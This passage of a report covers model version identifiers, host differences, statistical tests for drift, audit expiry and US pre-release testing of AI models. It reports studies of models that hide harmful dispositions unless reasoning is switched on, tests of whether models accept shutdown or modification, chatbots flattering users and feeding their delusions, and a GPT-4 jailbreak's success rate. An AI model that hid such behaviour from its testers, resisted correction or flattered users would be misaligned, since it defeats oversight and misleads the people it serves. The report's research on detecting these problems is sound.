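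Its successor, `deepseek-v4-flash`, had a version number in its name, but the model behind that name still changed. It began in April as a preview. On 31 July DeepSeek replaced the preview with a retrained model in the API, but left its own app on the old one. On 10 September it retired the retrained model and began temporarily sending requests for `deepseek-v4-flash` to V4.1 Flash, which has a new architecture. The same name therefore led to three models in under five months, which makes the nine out of nine for versioned identifiers less reassuring than it looks.

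DeepSeek now tells customers to use `deepseek-flash`, and moved that name to a new snapshot on 17 October. Google Cloud offers the same snapshot under the name DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash-1017 (*DeepSeek models*). A deployer that wants to log an exact name can therefore get one more easily from Google than from DeepSeek.

### The same model on two hosts

Many deployers rent a model from a cloud company (a *host*) rather than from the model's provider. In *Choosing a model*, Anthropic promises that models with the same snapshot date are identical on all platforms. That promise doesn't cover how each host runs the model, which varies.

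Abraham and Bucknall asked four questions about each of seven hosts: AWS Bedrock, Azure OpenAI, Google Vertex AI, Together AI, Groq, Fireworks AI and Replicate. Fireworks AI scored two points and the other six scored three. Four questions are too few to distinguish the hosts, and hosts with equal scores differ in ways that could matter to an applicant.

Azure's default content filter could block a letter in which an applicant describes the violence she fled, while the same letter might go through on OpenAI's own API. If the service's software treats a blocked request as a missing score, it may drop her application without anybody noticing.

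Numerical precision has subtler effects. A host can round each weight to fewer binary digits, which saves memory and makes the model cheaper to run. Together AI discloses that it serves some models in a format called BF16, with 16 bits per weight, and others in formats as small as MXFP4, with about four. Rounding slightly shifts the probabilities of the next token. This usually changes little, but when two tokens are nearly tied, it can change which one the model produces. At the employment service, the two tokens might be 69 and 70, on either side of the cut-off for a full reading. Together AI was the only one of the seven hosts to publish its precision settings, so an inspector generally can't find out whether two hosts use different precision.

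Retirement dates also differ between providers and hosts. Anthropic retired Claude 3 Haiku from its own API on 20 April 2026, while AWS Bedrock listed it until 10 September, 143 days later. An inspector who checked only Anthropic's retirement page might wrongly conclude that a service could not have used the model in June. For one of Cohere's models, the gap was eleven months. Some hosts also replace models themselves. Groq automatically moves requests for older versions of Meta's Llama models to newer ones.

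Even the identifiers vary between hosts. According to Anthropic, the snapshot it calls `claude-sonnet-4-5-20250929` is `anthropic.claude-sonnet-4-5-20250929-v1:0` on Amazon's service. The employment service should therefore log the host along with the identifier.

### Disclosure after release

The Foundation Model Transparency Index covers much more than versions, but some of its questions are relevant to them. Wan and colleagues found that companies disclose more when they release a model than afterwards. The average company met 69% of the criteria on release and 43% of those on monitoring after release. Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI met none of the monitoring criteria.

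All 13 companies publish a change log, but six, including Amazon, Meta and Mistral, disclose no protocol for versioning and retiring models. Without a published protocol, readers of the log can't tell which changes the company leaves out.

The average score fell from 58 points in 2024 to about 41 in 2025. Much of the drop may come from changes to the test, since 55 of the 100 questions were new and others had become stricter. But some companies did disclose less than before. In 2024 Amazon had promised to notify customers of new versions of its Titan models and give them time to switch. In 2025 it disclosed no versioning protocol for their successors, the Nova models.

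IBM met every criterion in both groups, including those on numerical precision and on legal action against good-faith researchers. This suggests that other companies could disclose more, although IBM sells mainly to businesses, which have more reason than consumers to ask for this information.

Some information may be going to governments instead. Partnership on AI's *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts* (2026) warns that voluntary commitments and recent laws increasingly favour private disclosure. That could be enough for a regulator who receives the information, but it doesn't help the employment service choose a model or a university group check the provider's account.

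### Repairing the chain

The easiest remedy is for the provider to return two version strings with every answer and for the deployer to store them. The first should identify the snapshot, and the second should change whenever the provider alters the system around the weights. Without the second string, an inspector could easily assume that an unchanged snapshot name means nothing else has changed, when even Anthropic's promise of a fixed model doesn't cover the systems around the weights.

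Chatbots need version strings most. Seven of the Scorecard's providers run both an API and a chatbot, and none discloses which dated snapshot the chatbot is using. When Chishti and colleagues tested Claude through its web interface, they could record only the visible model name and the time. With Claude Sonnet 4, a database function passed all their tests one day and failed a security test the next. They suspected a silent change in Anthropic's systems, but their results also varied between repeated runs of the same prompt, so the difference may have been due to chance. A version string would have helped them tell which explanation was right. Until chatbots provide version strings, an employment service that has to account for its scores should not let staff paste applications into chatbots.

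Publishing a map of aliases takes almost as little effort. Anthropic's *Models overview* included such a map in 2025 and explained that aliases typically move to a new snapshot within a week of its release. A deployer that logged only the alias could therefore be unsure for several days which version it was using. Anthropic's *Mendapatkan Model*, an Indonesian-language page for developers, describes a request that software can use to look up the snapshot behind an alias. The service could make this request before each batch of applications and store the result. A public map should keep its old entries, with the date and hour of each change, because the inspector who arrives in November needs to know where the alias pointed in March.

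Dated change logs take more work. Eight of the nine providers in the Scorecard keep one, but only three or four describe changes in the behaviour of existing models (the paper gives both numbers), and only two flag changes that affect safety. A full log would take staff time, and an entry announcing a looser filter could help people who want to get around it. A provider could reduce that risk by publishing only the date of such a change and giving the details to the regulator. It would also need a rule for which changes to include, and Abraham and Bucknall propose one based on three kinds of trigger.

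### What a hash can prove

A content hash is a short string that a program calculates from a file. Changing a single weight in the file produces a different string. Replicate labels each deployment with a hash and keeps older versions available. An evaluator can record the hash during a test and later compare it with the one in the employment service's log. If they match, the deployed files are identical to the tested ones. Abraham and Bucknall found no stronger link between a test and a served model at any other company they examined. The main cost is keeping old versions usable. For a very large model, the provider could save money by storing the files and loading them only when an inspector asks.

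With a closed model, the provider would calculate the hash itself, and outsiders without the weights could not repeat the calculation. Publishing the hash would still have some value because it would commit the provider to a particular file, and an inspector who later gained access to that file could detect a false hash.

A matching hash also doesn't verify parts of the system that weren't hashed. In August 2025, a fault in how Anthropic's system picked tokens gave customers worse answers, but a hash of the weights would have matched throughout. Providers could hash their system prompts and classifiers too, and publish only the hashes. This would keep the prompts secret, while an inspector who obtained one could check whether it was the version in use in March.

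Routing is harder to establish because it can differ from one request to the next. A hash of the router's rules could show that the rules had stayed the same, but not which model or group of servers handled a particular application. The provider would have to record the snapshot, the route, and the versions of the prompt and classifiers for every request. The privacy risk would be modest because the record need not include the applicant's letter, though storage would cost more as traffic grew. The inspector would still depend on the provider's honesty, but if the law required such records, a regulator could penalise a provider for falsifying them.

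### Permission to test

An outsider who doubts a provider's account can run their own tests if the contract allows it. Six of the nine providers have terms that restrict or might restrict such testing.

| Provider | Scorecard points | Share of possible points | Terms that may restrict benchmarking |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 23 | 62.2% | Yes |
| Cohere | 22 | 62.9% | Yes, explicitly |
| Anthropic | 20 | 54.1% | Yes |
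| Google | 18 | 48.6% | Yes |
| xAI | 15 | 40.5% | Yes |
| Mistral | 15 | 40.5% | Yes |
| DeepSeek | 15 | 40.5% | No |
| AI21 | 12 | 34.3% | No |
| Meta | 8 | 21.6% | No |

(Cohere has a slightly higher share than OpenAI because two questions about chatbots did not apply to it.)

The four providers with the most points all have such terms, so a regulator should not take good documentation as a sign that a company welcomes outside checks. The count of six combines two kinds of terms. Cohere forbids using its service for "benchmarking or competitive purposes", while the other five have broader clauses against building competing products, which a provider could plausibly interpret as covering benchmarking. In July 2025 Anthropic used such a clause to cut off OpenAI's access to Claude, and press reports mentioned benchmarking among its concerns. OpenAI is a direct competitor, so the case is weak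 evidence that a university would get the same treatment, but the risk may still deter a small research group.

Abraham and Bucknall propose a legal safe harbour for people who test models in good faith for research, auditing or public oversight. To qualify, testers might have to publish their methods, have no commercial aim and notify the provider within a set period. Somebody would have to decide who counts as a genuine researcher, and a rival could try to qualify through a friendly institute. Notifying the provider after the test would be safer, because a provider warned in advance could treat the testers' requests differently from everyone else's.

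A safe harbour needs legislation, but a public body can protect its own tests sooner. When the employment service next buys access to a model, it can ask for a contract that lets it run its 2,000 old applications through the model whenever it likes and give the results to its regulator.

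## Measuring whether behaviour has changed

With a complete log, the employment service would know which version scored an applicant in March and which one scores applicants now, but not whether the two versions treat her differently. *Behavioural drift* is any measured difference in how a served model responds to the same inputs at two dates. To find it, somebody has to send the same inputs on both dates and compare the answers. But a model generates its words partly at random, so the answers will differ somewhat even if nobody has changed the model.

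### One comparison from start to finish

The service already has a fixed set of prompts, its 2,000 old applications. It should also freeze everything it sends with them, including the system prompt, the settings and the order of the requests, as well as the program that extracts the score from each answer.

Before testing a new version, the service runs the current one through the whole set twice. Suppose 60 applications, or 3%, score above the cut-off of 70 in one run and below it in the other. Those differences are noise, and any later comparison will contain about the same amount.

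Suppose the new version then moves 110 applications across the cut-off compared with the first run, with 80 dropping below it and 30 rising above. If the new version were neither stricter nor more lenient, the split would be about 55 to 55, and chance would produce one as uneven as 80 to 30 only a few times in a million. So the new version is stricter, and 50 fewer applicants in 2,000 get a full reading. Comparing each application's two results makes the test more sensitive, because the differences between strong and weak applicants cancel out.

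Statistics can't settle whether those 50 matter. They may all be applicants whom the staff would have turned down anyway, or they may share a foreign diploma. The second possibility is hard to check. If 120 of the 2,000 applicants have foreign diplomas and 30% of them normally score 70 or more, a simple comparison of the two versions' rates would reliably detect a drop only if the rate fell by at least half, to 15% or less. Pairing each applicant's scores helps, but a test set large enough to measure the average can still include too few of the people a regulator worries about most.

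The service should decide what size of change it would act on before it sees any results, because almost any result is easy to excuse afterwards. Chishti and colleagues suggest a separate threshold for each kind of risk. In their example of a programming assistant, more than 95% of database tasks must pass their tests, every structured answer must have a valid format, and no code may fail a security check. They admit that they chose the thresholds in their own trial by intuition. Requiring 100% is also a problem when answers vary at random, because a model that gets the format right 99.9% of the time has an 86% chance of failing at least once in 2,000 prompts, even if nothing has changed.

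### How many prompts it takes

For a yes-or-no result, such as whether an answer is harmful, a standard formula gives the number of prompts needed for each version:

`n = 7.85 × [p1(1 − p1) + p2(1 − p2)] / (p2 − p1)^2`

Here *p1* is the old rate and *p2* is the new one. The 7.85 comes from the conventional choices of 5% significance, which means the test raises a false alarm one time in twenty when nothing has changed, and 80% power, which means it detects a real change from *p1* to *p2* four times in five. The corresponding points on the normal curve are 1.96 and 0.84, and 7.85 is the square of their sum. For a rise from 2% to 4%, the bracket is 0.058 and the squared difference is 0.0004, so *n* is about 1,140.

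| Rise in harmful answers | Prompts per version |
|---|---|
| 10% to 15% | 680 |
| 2% to 4% | 1,140 |
| 2% to 3% | 3,820 |
| 1 to 2 in 1,000 | 23,500 |
| 1 to 2 in 10,000 | 235,000 |

The employment service's 2,000 applications would be enough for the second row but not the third. The last row is impractical for human graders, since one person spending a minute on each answer would need about four working years to grade both versions. A tester can reduce the number of answers needed by choosing prompts that are likely to provoke the harm. If harmful answers rise from 2% to 4% on those prompts, 1,140 prompts are enough to detect it, but the result no longer gives the rate that ordinary users would see.

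A tester who finds no harmful answers should report how high the true rate could still be. If none of 2,000 answers is harmful, the true rate could be as high as about 15 in 10,000, at 95% confidence. That result can't rule out a doubling from 1 to 2 in 10,000.

Testing many groups at once makes false alarms more likely. If the service compares 20 groups of applicants at 5% significance and nothing has changed, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95^20, or 64%, assuming the tests are independent. The simplest correction divides the 5% by 20 and counts only p-values below 0.25%. This also makes real changes harder to detect, so the number of prompts needed rises from the 1,140 in the table to about 2,170. A service with a fixed set of applications therefore does better to choose a few comparisons in advance than to test every possible group.

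### Checking the measuring instrument

Many studies of drift report one rate before and one after, but not how large a change they could have missed. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, borrows a laboratory's routine for checking a scale, which is to weigh the same object twice, weigh a known weight, and state the smallest difference the scale can detect.

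Kaplan's questions test whether a model declines resources it doesn't need, whether it accepts being stopped or modified, and whether it refuses harmful requests. The first two sets have 30 questions each, in six paraphrases, so a model answers 180 prompts per set. Kaplan counts them as 30, because a model that answers one paraphrase badly will probably answer the others badly too. (The employment service would face the same trap if its 2,000 applications came from 300 people who had each applied several times.)

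To check whether the test reports a difference when nothing has changed, Kaplan sampled 40 set-ups of two small open models, Qwen3.5-9B and Llama 3.1 8B, twice each. On the questions about resources, the test found a difference in 2 of the 40, as expected with a 5% false alarm rate. To check the test against known changes, Kaplan trained the models on 6,000 medical questions and varied the share of subtly harmful answers from none to all.

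The smallest change that a test like this can reliably detect is 2.8 standard errors (1.96 plus 0.84 again). On the questions about resources, that was about 3 percentage points for Qwen when it reasoned before answering, and 6.5 to 11 points for Llama and for Qwen without reasoning, whose answers vary more. On the 35 questions about harmful requests, the smallest detectable change was 11 to 23 points. Halving any of these figures requires four times as many questions. Improving the grader would help much less than adding questions, because most of the noise came from the models and only 2 to 16% from the AI that graded them.

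The most worrying result is that a model's bad behaviour can depend on whether reasoning is switched on. After training on data that was 75% harmful, Qwen answered the questions about resources about as well as a version trained only on correct advice, as long as it reasoned first. With reasoning off, the same model scored 30 points lower. A tester who used the default setting would have passed the model, and an operator who later turned reasoning off to save money would have seen the bad behaviour. Providers do change this setting, as Anthropic did when it lowered the default for Claude Code. Still, Kaplan damaged two small models on purpose, and nobody has shown that a routine update to a large model causes a similar hidden problem. Even so, testing with reasoning both on and off, and recording which setting was used, is easy enough to be worth doing.

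An overall average would also have hidden the damage. In Kaplan's preliminary run, the average over seven dispositions did not change, while the score on self-interest fell by about 18 points. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) reports the same pattern in Claude, a commercial model. One component of the measured bias halved while a closely related one stayed exactly the same, even though the model identifier had not changed.

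### What a falling score means

*How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023), the study that made drift famous, compared the March and June snapshots of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on the same questions. GPT-4's accuracy at telling prime numbers from composite ones fell from 84.0% to 51.1%, while GPT-3.5's rose from 49.6% to 76.2%. The share of GPT-4's programs that ran exactly as delivered fell from 52% to 10%. Other changes were improvements. For example, a well-known trick for getting forbidden answers out of GPT-4 worked 78% of the time in March and 31% in June.

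In at least one test, Chen and colleagues also measured how much answers varied by chance. GPT-3.5's answers to 27% of opinion-poll questions changed between the March and June snapshots. When the researchers ran each snapshot twice, answers differed between the two runs on 2.8% of the questions for March and 7.0% for June, so chance explains only a small part of the 27%.

The study compared two known versions, both of which OpenAI offered by name. It shows how much an update can change, but it does not show whether a fixed snapshot's behaviour stays the same. Later writers sometimes mistakenly cite it as proof of silent updates. Chishti and colleagues, for example, describe the fall in working code as happening "without any version change".

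The sharpest criticism came from an essay, *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, which distinguishes what a model can do from how it behaves. The June version of GPT-4 had started to wrap its programs in formatting marks, and the test counted those programs as failures. When Chen and colleagues later tested only the code, they found that it had improved, with GPT-4's score rising from 52% in March to 70% in June.

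The first version of the prime number test contained only primes. The essay reported that, when given composite numbers, the March GPT-4 nearly always answered "prime" and the June one nearly always "composite", so neither could do the task. Chen and colleagues then added 500 composite numbers to their test, and accuracy still fell from 84.0% to 51.1%. The essay's test had excluded composites with small factors, while most of those that Chen and colleagues drew are divisible by 2, 3 or 5, which makes them easy to recognise as composite. Both tests showed the June version answering "composite" almost every time. It did so for 98.7% of the numbers, which gives about 50% accuracy on a balanced set. The same pair of versions therefore shows a large decline or hardly any, depending on which composite numbers are in the test.

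A change in format can harm an applicant even if the model's ability is unchanged. If the employment service's software accepts only "72" and the model starts to write "Score: 72", the software may lose her application however well the model judged it. One of GPT-4's scores for following instructions fell from 99.5% to 0.5%. In the example Chen and colleagues give, the model still put its answer in square brackets as asked but had begun to capitalise the first letter. A programmer can repair a format problem in an afternoon, while a change in judgement may mean going back to the old version. The service should therefore store the full answers as well as the scores it extracts from them.

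Comparing stored answers also shows changes that cancel out in the average. On a medical licensing exam, GPT-4's accuracy fell only from 86.6% to 82.4%, yet 12.2% of its answers differed, because the June version corrected some old mistakes and made new ones. If each answer decided something about a person, some people would be wrongly judged where the earlier version would have been right, even though average accuracy changed little.

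### One model name, a year apart

*Auditing a Moving Target* (Facchini, 2026) examined whether a fixed snapshot of a model behaves the same over time. Facchini asked models from five providers to act as venture capitalists and decide whether to invest in a startup, and how much. The founders differed only in name and university. The study used 36 names, signalling gender and six origins, and six universities, three of them elite (Harvard, Oxford and Tsinghua). Testing a model on one pitch took 5,400 calls, and the whole study took 248,400, made in September 2025, September 2026 and October 2026.

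Of the four models Facchini tested in 2025, only OpenAI's snapshot `gpt-4.1-2025-04-14` was still available through the same service a year later. Google and Mistral had retired theirs, and the hosting company Together AI had withdrawn DeepSeek's from the service Facchini used. The OpenAI model received exactly the same prompts in both years, but its pattern of preferences changed. The average extra amount it gave founders from elite universities fell from €16,950 in 2025 to €12,966 in 2026, and a preference for French over white American names disappeared.

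The strength of this evidence depends on what counts as an independent observation. A difference this large across all nine effects together would arise by chance about once in 200 times. If each call counts as a separate observation, the fall in the elite premium is also statistically significant. But the calls reuse 36 names, and when Facchini treats the names as the independent units, no single effect remains significant after correction for multiple tests. A further test rules out a change in the elite premium large enough to meet the conventional threshold for a small effect. The snapshot's behaviour therefore probably changed, but if an auditor had reported in 2025 that it favoured elite founders, that finding would still hold.

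Facchini also repeated the test only once for each model, which is another reason for caution. GPT-4.1 gave nearly the same elite premium in September and October 2026, which suggests that the measurement is stable. Over the same five weeks, Claude Fable 5.1's premium grew from 0.71 to 0.88 standard deviations, although the model's name did not change. That was a larger change than GPT-4.1's over a year, when its premium fell from 0.47 to 0.37. Without more repeats, nobody can say how much of either change is ordinary variation.

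The direction of the bias was much more stable than its size. Elite founders got more money in all 16 tests on the original pitch, and in 33 of 36 combinations of model and pitch after Facchini varied the business. The size changed in the replacement models, and DeepSeek's bias also shifted from how much founders received towards whether they were funded. Among funded founders, its elite gap shrank from €30,435 to €9,403, while the gap in the share who got funding grew from 7 to 33 percentage points. An audit of the amounts alone would have shown a big improvement.

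Facchini discloses that three of the four hypotheses were formed after the data from the first two rounds: that every model would favour elite founders, that the effects under an unchanged name would differ between the years, and that replacements would differ from the originals. These are better read as patterns found in the data than as confirmed predictions. Only the fourth, that the premium would appear for every model and every pitch, had its direction fixed before Facchini collected the data for it, on 18 October 2026. Strictly speaking, it failed, because three combinations of model and pitch fell short.

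### When an audit expires

Facchini also checked the providers' documents for how much notice they promise before retiring a model. The promised notice ranges from none to six months.

| Company | Notice promised for standard models | Notice given for the models Facchini used |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 6 months | 3 months |
| Mistral | 6 months | 3 months |
| Anthropic | 60 days | Model still in service |
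| Together AI (host of DeepSeek) | 2 to 3 weeks | Only a removal date found |
| Google | None | About 3.5 months |

In the two cases where Facchini could compare the notice promised with the notice given, OpenAI gave half of what it had promised. Its policy allows shorter notice for safety or legal reasons, but it gave no reason. Providers make these promises in documentation they can edit at any time, and none of the standard contracts guarantees a stable model. A provider can also switch the model behind a name. Google released `gemini-3.7-flash` on 13 August 2026, and from 8 October it sent requests for that name to Gemini 3.8 Flash. An audit done on the release day would have been out of date for that name after eight weeks.

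New York City's Local Law 144 allows much longer than that. Since July 2023 it has required employers to commission an independent bias audit of the AI tools they use in hiring, and the result can serve as evidence for up to a year. Consider an employer whose tool ran on one of the three models that Facchini lost and was audited on 14 September 2025. The model went out of service between 14 May and 1 June 2026, so the employer could have relied on the audit for another three and a half to four months while the tool ran on a different model. With DeepSeek's model, moving to another host might have avoided this. No promised notice period is close to a year, so an employer that buys a model on the day of its audit can't count on having it until the next one.

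A shorter interval between audits would help only a little, because models don't change on a schedule. It would be better for the audit to name the snapshot, host and settings it covers, and to expire when any of them is replaced, or after a year at most. Between audits, the employer could run a fixed set of job applications through the system every month to check for unannounced changes. This costs far less than a new audit, but the employer must have kept the applications and the original results.

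Facchini proposes auditing a provider's successive models as a class, because the bias persisted after the models were replaced. An employer with such an audit in 2025 could have predicted that the next model would probably favour elite universities too, but not by how much, or that DeepSeek's bias would move from the amount to the decision. Facchini also chose this bias because it was large and present in every model. The effects of founders' origin, which are closer to what a hiring audit is meant to detect, were smaller and much less stable. Nobody has repeated the experiment with hiring decisions. The case against a fixed year therefore rests mainly on the retirement dates, which are documented, and less on the measured drift.

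### Cheap alarms

Running 2,000 applications every day would be expensive and mostly wasteful. Several research groups have built cheaper tests that check only whether anything about a served model has changed.

*Model Equality Testing* (2024) compares models by the text of their answers. The tester collects answers to the same prompts from two sources, or from one source at two dates, and counts the substitutions needed to turn one answer into another. If answers from different sources are clearly further apart than answers from the same source, the tester concludes that the models differ.

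Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, test whether a model has changed by comparing the probabilities it assigns to tokens on different dates. They send the single letter "x" and ask for one token in reply, along with the model's probabilities for the most likely tokens. These probabilities vary even when nothing has changed, partly because a server processes many customers' requests together. The test therefore averages several readings from each date and measures the gap between the averages, then shuffles the readings between the dates to see how often chance produces a gap as large. It could detect a change after a single step of further training. Checking GPT-4.1 every hour for a year would cost 14 cents, compared with $146 for model equality testing and $332 for a short algebra exam.

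Chauvin and colleagues tested how well different methods could tell 290 altered models from their originals, using small models they had altered themselves. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, their method scored 0.92, an algebra exam 0.88 and model equality testing 0.67. They also monitored 189 commercial services every hour for more than four months and found likely changes at several hosts, including nine across 14 services at Fireworks, but outsiders can't check how many of those changes were real.

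The main obstacle is limited access to token probabilities. Only 23% of the services reachable through OpenRouter, a large gateway to AI models, return them. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) describes a method that needs only the text. It searches for prompts where two tokens are almost equally likely to come next, so that a tiny change in the model's weights can alter which one it produces, and then tracks how often each appears. The method did about as well as those that use probabilities, at a thirtieth of the cost of the next best text-only method.

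These tests can miss changes and raise false alarms. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) reports that model equality testing usually failed to detect when a host had replaced a smaller model with a version that had less precise weights. The test could also report a difference between two copies of the same model running on different software. Whether that is a false alarm depends on the test's purpose. A customer who suspects fraud wants to know whether the model itself has changed, while the employment service cares about any change that could affect a score. Chauvin and colleagues deliberately count changes to both the model and the software.

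An hourly test also has to be very strict. At 5% significance, it would raise about 440 false alarms a year. At one in 100,000, it would raise one roughly every eleven years but would miss some small changes. Even a true alarm shows only that something has changed, and a single step of training may not affect any applicant. The alarm is therefore best used as a trigger for the service to run its 2,000 applications.

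### Was it the provider?

Even if the applications confirm that the scores have changed, the provider may not have updated the model, as a small case from 2026 shows.

Liu (2026), in *A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics*, used a fixed snapshot of GPT-4o as a judge. Another program tried different styles of answer and drifted towards those the judge preferred, and Liu measured how far habits from one kind of task carried over to another. Zero means no carry-over, and Liu calls anything above 0.5 strong. In May, eight runs averaged 1.18, and none was below 0.7. In June, Liu repeated the eight runs under the same snapshot name, and all scored exactly zero. Liu concluded that the "only plausible explanation is a silent model update".

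Chance is certainly not the explanation. But Liu's requests had gone through an intermediary that resells access to GPT-4o, and on 27 June the strong effect returned through a different intermediary. If OpenAI had changed the snapshot, the second route should also have shown zero, unless OpenAI had already undone the change. A problem at the first intermediary fits better. It might have served another model under the same name, or its requests might have failed. Eight results of exactly zero look more like a fault than a change in the model's judgements, and Liu discarded another batch of zeros from GPT-4o as a data artefact. Still, none of this is proven, and the cause could be OpenAI, the intermediary or Liu's own software. Liu's paper also contradicts itself about the rerun of 27 June, listing it as an official API replication but saying elsewhere that nobody attempted one.

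A change in how a test is run can sometimes look like a change in the model. *Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms* (2026) compares scores that chatbots gave to the same items on different days. For every model, scores from consecutive days differed more than scores from two runs on the same day. The paper concludes that the most likely cause was the order of the items, which changed from day to day, rather than daily drift in the models. Every model's scores jumped at the same time, which a change at one provider would not explain.

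The same reasoning can strengthen a case against a provider. In *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026) tested chatbots in long conversations with a simulated user who had delusional or conspiratorial ideas. They compared their October 2025 results with August results from an earlier project, SpiralBench. In August, ChatGPT-5 showed about ten times as much harmful behaviour, such as flattery and feeding the delusion, as helpful behaviour. By October, that ratio had roughly reversed. ChatGPT-4o hardly changed between the same two rounds, so a difference in the two teams' methods is unlikely to explain the reversal.

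The comparison rests on 14 opening prompts, and an AI did the grading. The model name, `gpt-5-chat-latest`, was also an alias, so the developer could have updated the model behind it without breaking a promise. Kirgis and colleagues say such changes make safety testing "practically for naught", which is too strong, because one of the two models they tested stayed the same. The study's more useful warning is that how a model is accessed matters as much as when it is tested. ChatGPT-4o showed nearly twice as much harmful behaviour through the API as in the chat window, where most people use it. A regulator who wants to know what the public sees has to test the chat window.

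Occasionally a model's answers contain a sign of what changed. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* reports that a Claude model reasoned before answering in 59% of runs in June and later did so in 100%, under the same identifier. It also refused two veterinary questions that it used to answer. Both changes are compatible with Anthropic's promise of fixed weights, and they suggest that something in the system around the weights had changed.

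The employment service can trace the cause in much the same way. If it has stored the exact text of its requests, as Facchini did, it can rule out a change in its own prompt. It can then send the applications through both its host and the provider's own API, and run the same test on a second company's model as a control. If only the first model has changed, and on both routes, the cause is probably at the provider. If Chauvin and colleagues' test was already running, it can help narrow down the hour of the change. The service still won't know whether the weights, a classifier or a server setting changed, but it can ask the provider what it altered on that date.

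## Testing a new version before release

When a provider changes a model without changing its name, the employment service can measure the change only after the new version has scored some applicants. Staff can still review those applications themselves, but if a new model enables a cyberattack on a hospital, nobody can undo it. Governments worried about such attacks therefore want to test a version while its provider can still delay or change it.

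### What a government tester does

Suppose a provider plans to release a model in a month and gives a public testing institute access today. The provider and the institute first agree who may see the model, how the institute will protect it from theft and what the institute may publish. The testers then send the model tasks, much as a customer would. They also need more access than a customer has, because if the model refuses to write an attack, they can't otherwise tell whether it lacks the skill or a safeguard stopped it.

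Developers often give the US government's testing centre models with reduced or missing safeguards, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Suppose a model produces a working attack in 40 of 100 attempts with its safeguards off, and in one of 100 with them on. The model is capable but fairly well guarded. A tester who saw only the second result might think the model was weak, and so underestimate the harm it could do once somebody found a way round the safeguards.

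The testers also run the previous version on the same tasks, with the same tools and limits, to see how much danger the release adds. If the new model completes 12 of 40 attack tasks, the release adds little danger if the old model, which the public already has, completes 11, but a good deal if it completes only two. But comparing each version only with the one before it can miss a slow rise. A model that gains two points in each of ten updates gains 20 in total, even though none of the ten comparisons may look alarming. Testers can avoid this by keeping one old version as a fixed reference, provided the company keeps it running.

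The testers send their report to the provider, which may retrain the model, strengthen a safeguard or postpone the release. In a voluntary scheme, the provider also makes the final decision on release, so the testers' influence depends on the provider's goodwill and on what else the government could do to the company.

American tests of this kind concentrate on national security. They would not tell the employment service whether a new version treats foreign diplomas fairly.

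### The American centre and the executive order

The main American tester is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department's standards agency, NIST. It announced its first agreements, with Anthropic and OpenAI, in August 2024 and has since renegotiated them to reflect the Trump administration's priorities, MeriTalk reports. In May 2026 it added Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. By then it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models. The announcement gives no results, so the count does not show whether the tests changed any release.

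Two features of these agreements suit models that keep changing. The agreements cover testing after release as well as before, so the centre can test a model again when its provider alters it. They also let experts from across the government test models in classified settings. These experts may know of attack methods that a company's staff do not.

The centre's independence is less certain. It is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). In November, PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported that the centre's officials had started giving informal reports to a White House office at the administration's request. Political staff need to know what the tests find, but if those staff also negotiate with the companies, they could press the testers to rush the tests of one company's model or prolong those of another's.

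President Trump created a second route on 2 June 2026 with an executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. An earlier draft would have required companies to undergo a 90-day review before release. According to The Next Web, Trump rejected it on 21 May because he feared it would weaken America's lead in AI. The signed order is voluntary and expressly rules out mandatory licensing or clearance of new models. Within days, OpenAI announced that it would comply (Dent, 2026, *OpenAI will let the US government review its AI models before release*).

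The order has the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decide which models are "covered frontier models", using a classified test of their hacking abilities. Developers can then give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they release it to "other trusted partners", whom the government helps to choose. The public may have to wait longer than these partners, though news reports often describe the period as 30 days before public release. The order sets no minimum, so a company that offered three days would comply. Because the test covers only hacking, a model that was unusually helpful with biological weapons but mediocre at breaking into computers would not qualify.

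The order does not mention updates to a model that the NSA has already designated. If each new version needed its own 30 days, OpenAI's releases of September 2026 would have looked like this:

| Version | Release | Start of a 30-day test |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 3 September | 4 August |
| GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna | 22 September | 23 August |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 29 September | 30 August |

If every version had to be tested for a full month before release, the testers would have had four models from one company to test at once from 30 August to 3 September. OpenAI would also have had to finish GPT-6.1 Sol more than three weeks before it released GPT-6 Sol, the version that 6.1 was meant to improve on. Testing every version for that long would therefore require either slower releases or many more testers. More likely, the government would test a few major versions thoroughly and the rest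 lightly or not at all.

### The GPT-5.6 preview

The government made its first request under this new approach three weeks after the order, before the framework for carrying it out existed. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reported on 25 June that two White House offices had asked OpenAI to restrict its next model, GPT-5.6, to a small group of government-approved partners. It was the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to limit a model before launch. A source told Axios that the reason was the model's ability, which was comparable to that of Anthropic's Mythos.

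OpenAI agreed. It opened a restricted preview to around 20 companies on 26 June, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026), and released the model broadly 13 days later, on 9 July, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool* (2026).

It is hard to say how voluntary this was. The executive order rules out mandatory clearance, but according to Axios's source, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wanted to be sure that every relevant part of the government had "tested and approved" the model. Earlier that month, Anthropic had withdrawn Claude Fable 5 after a directive from Lutnick's department, so OpenAI had a recent example of what might follow a refusal. But the source also said that OpenAI had started working with the administration on the release before that happened.

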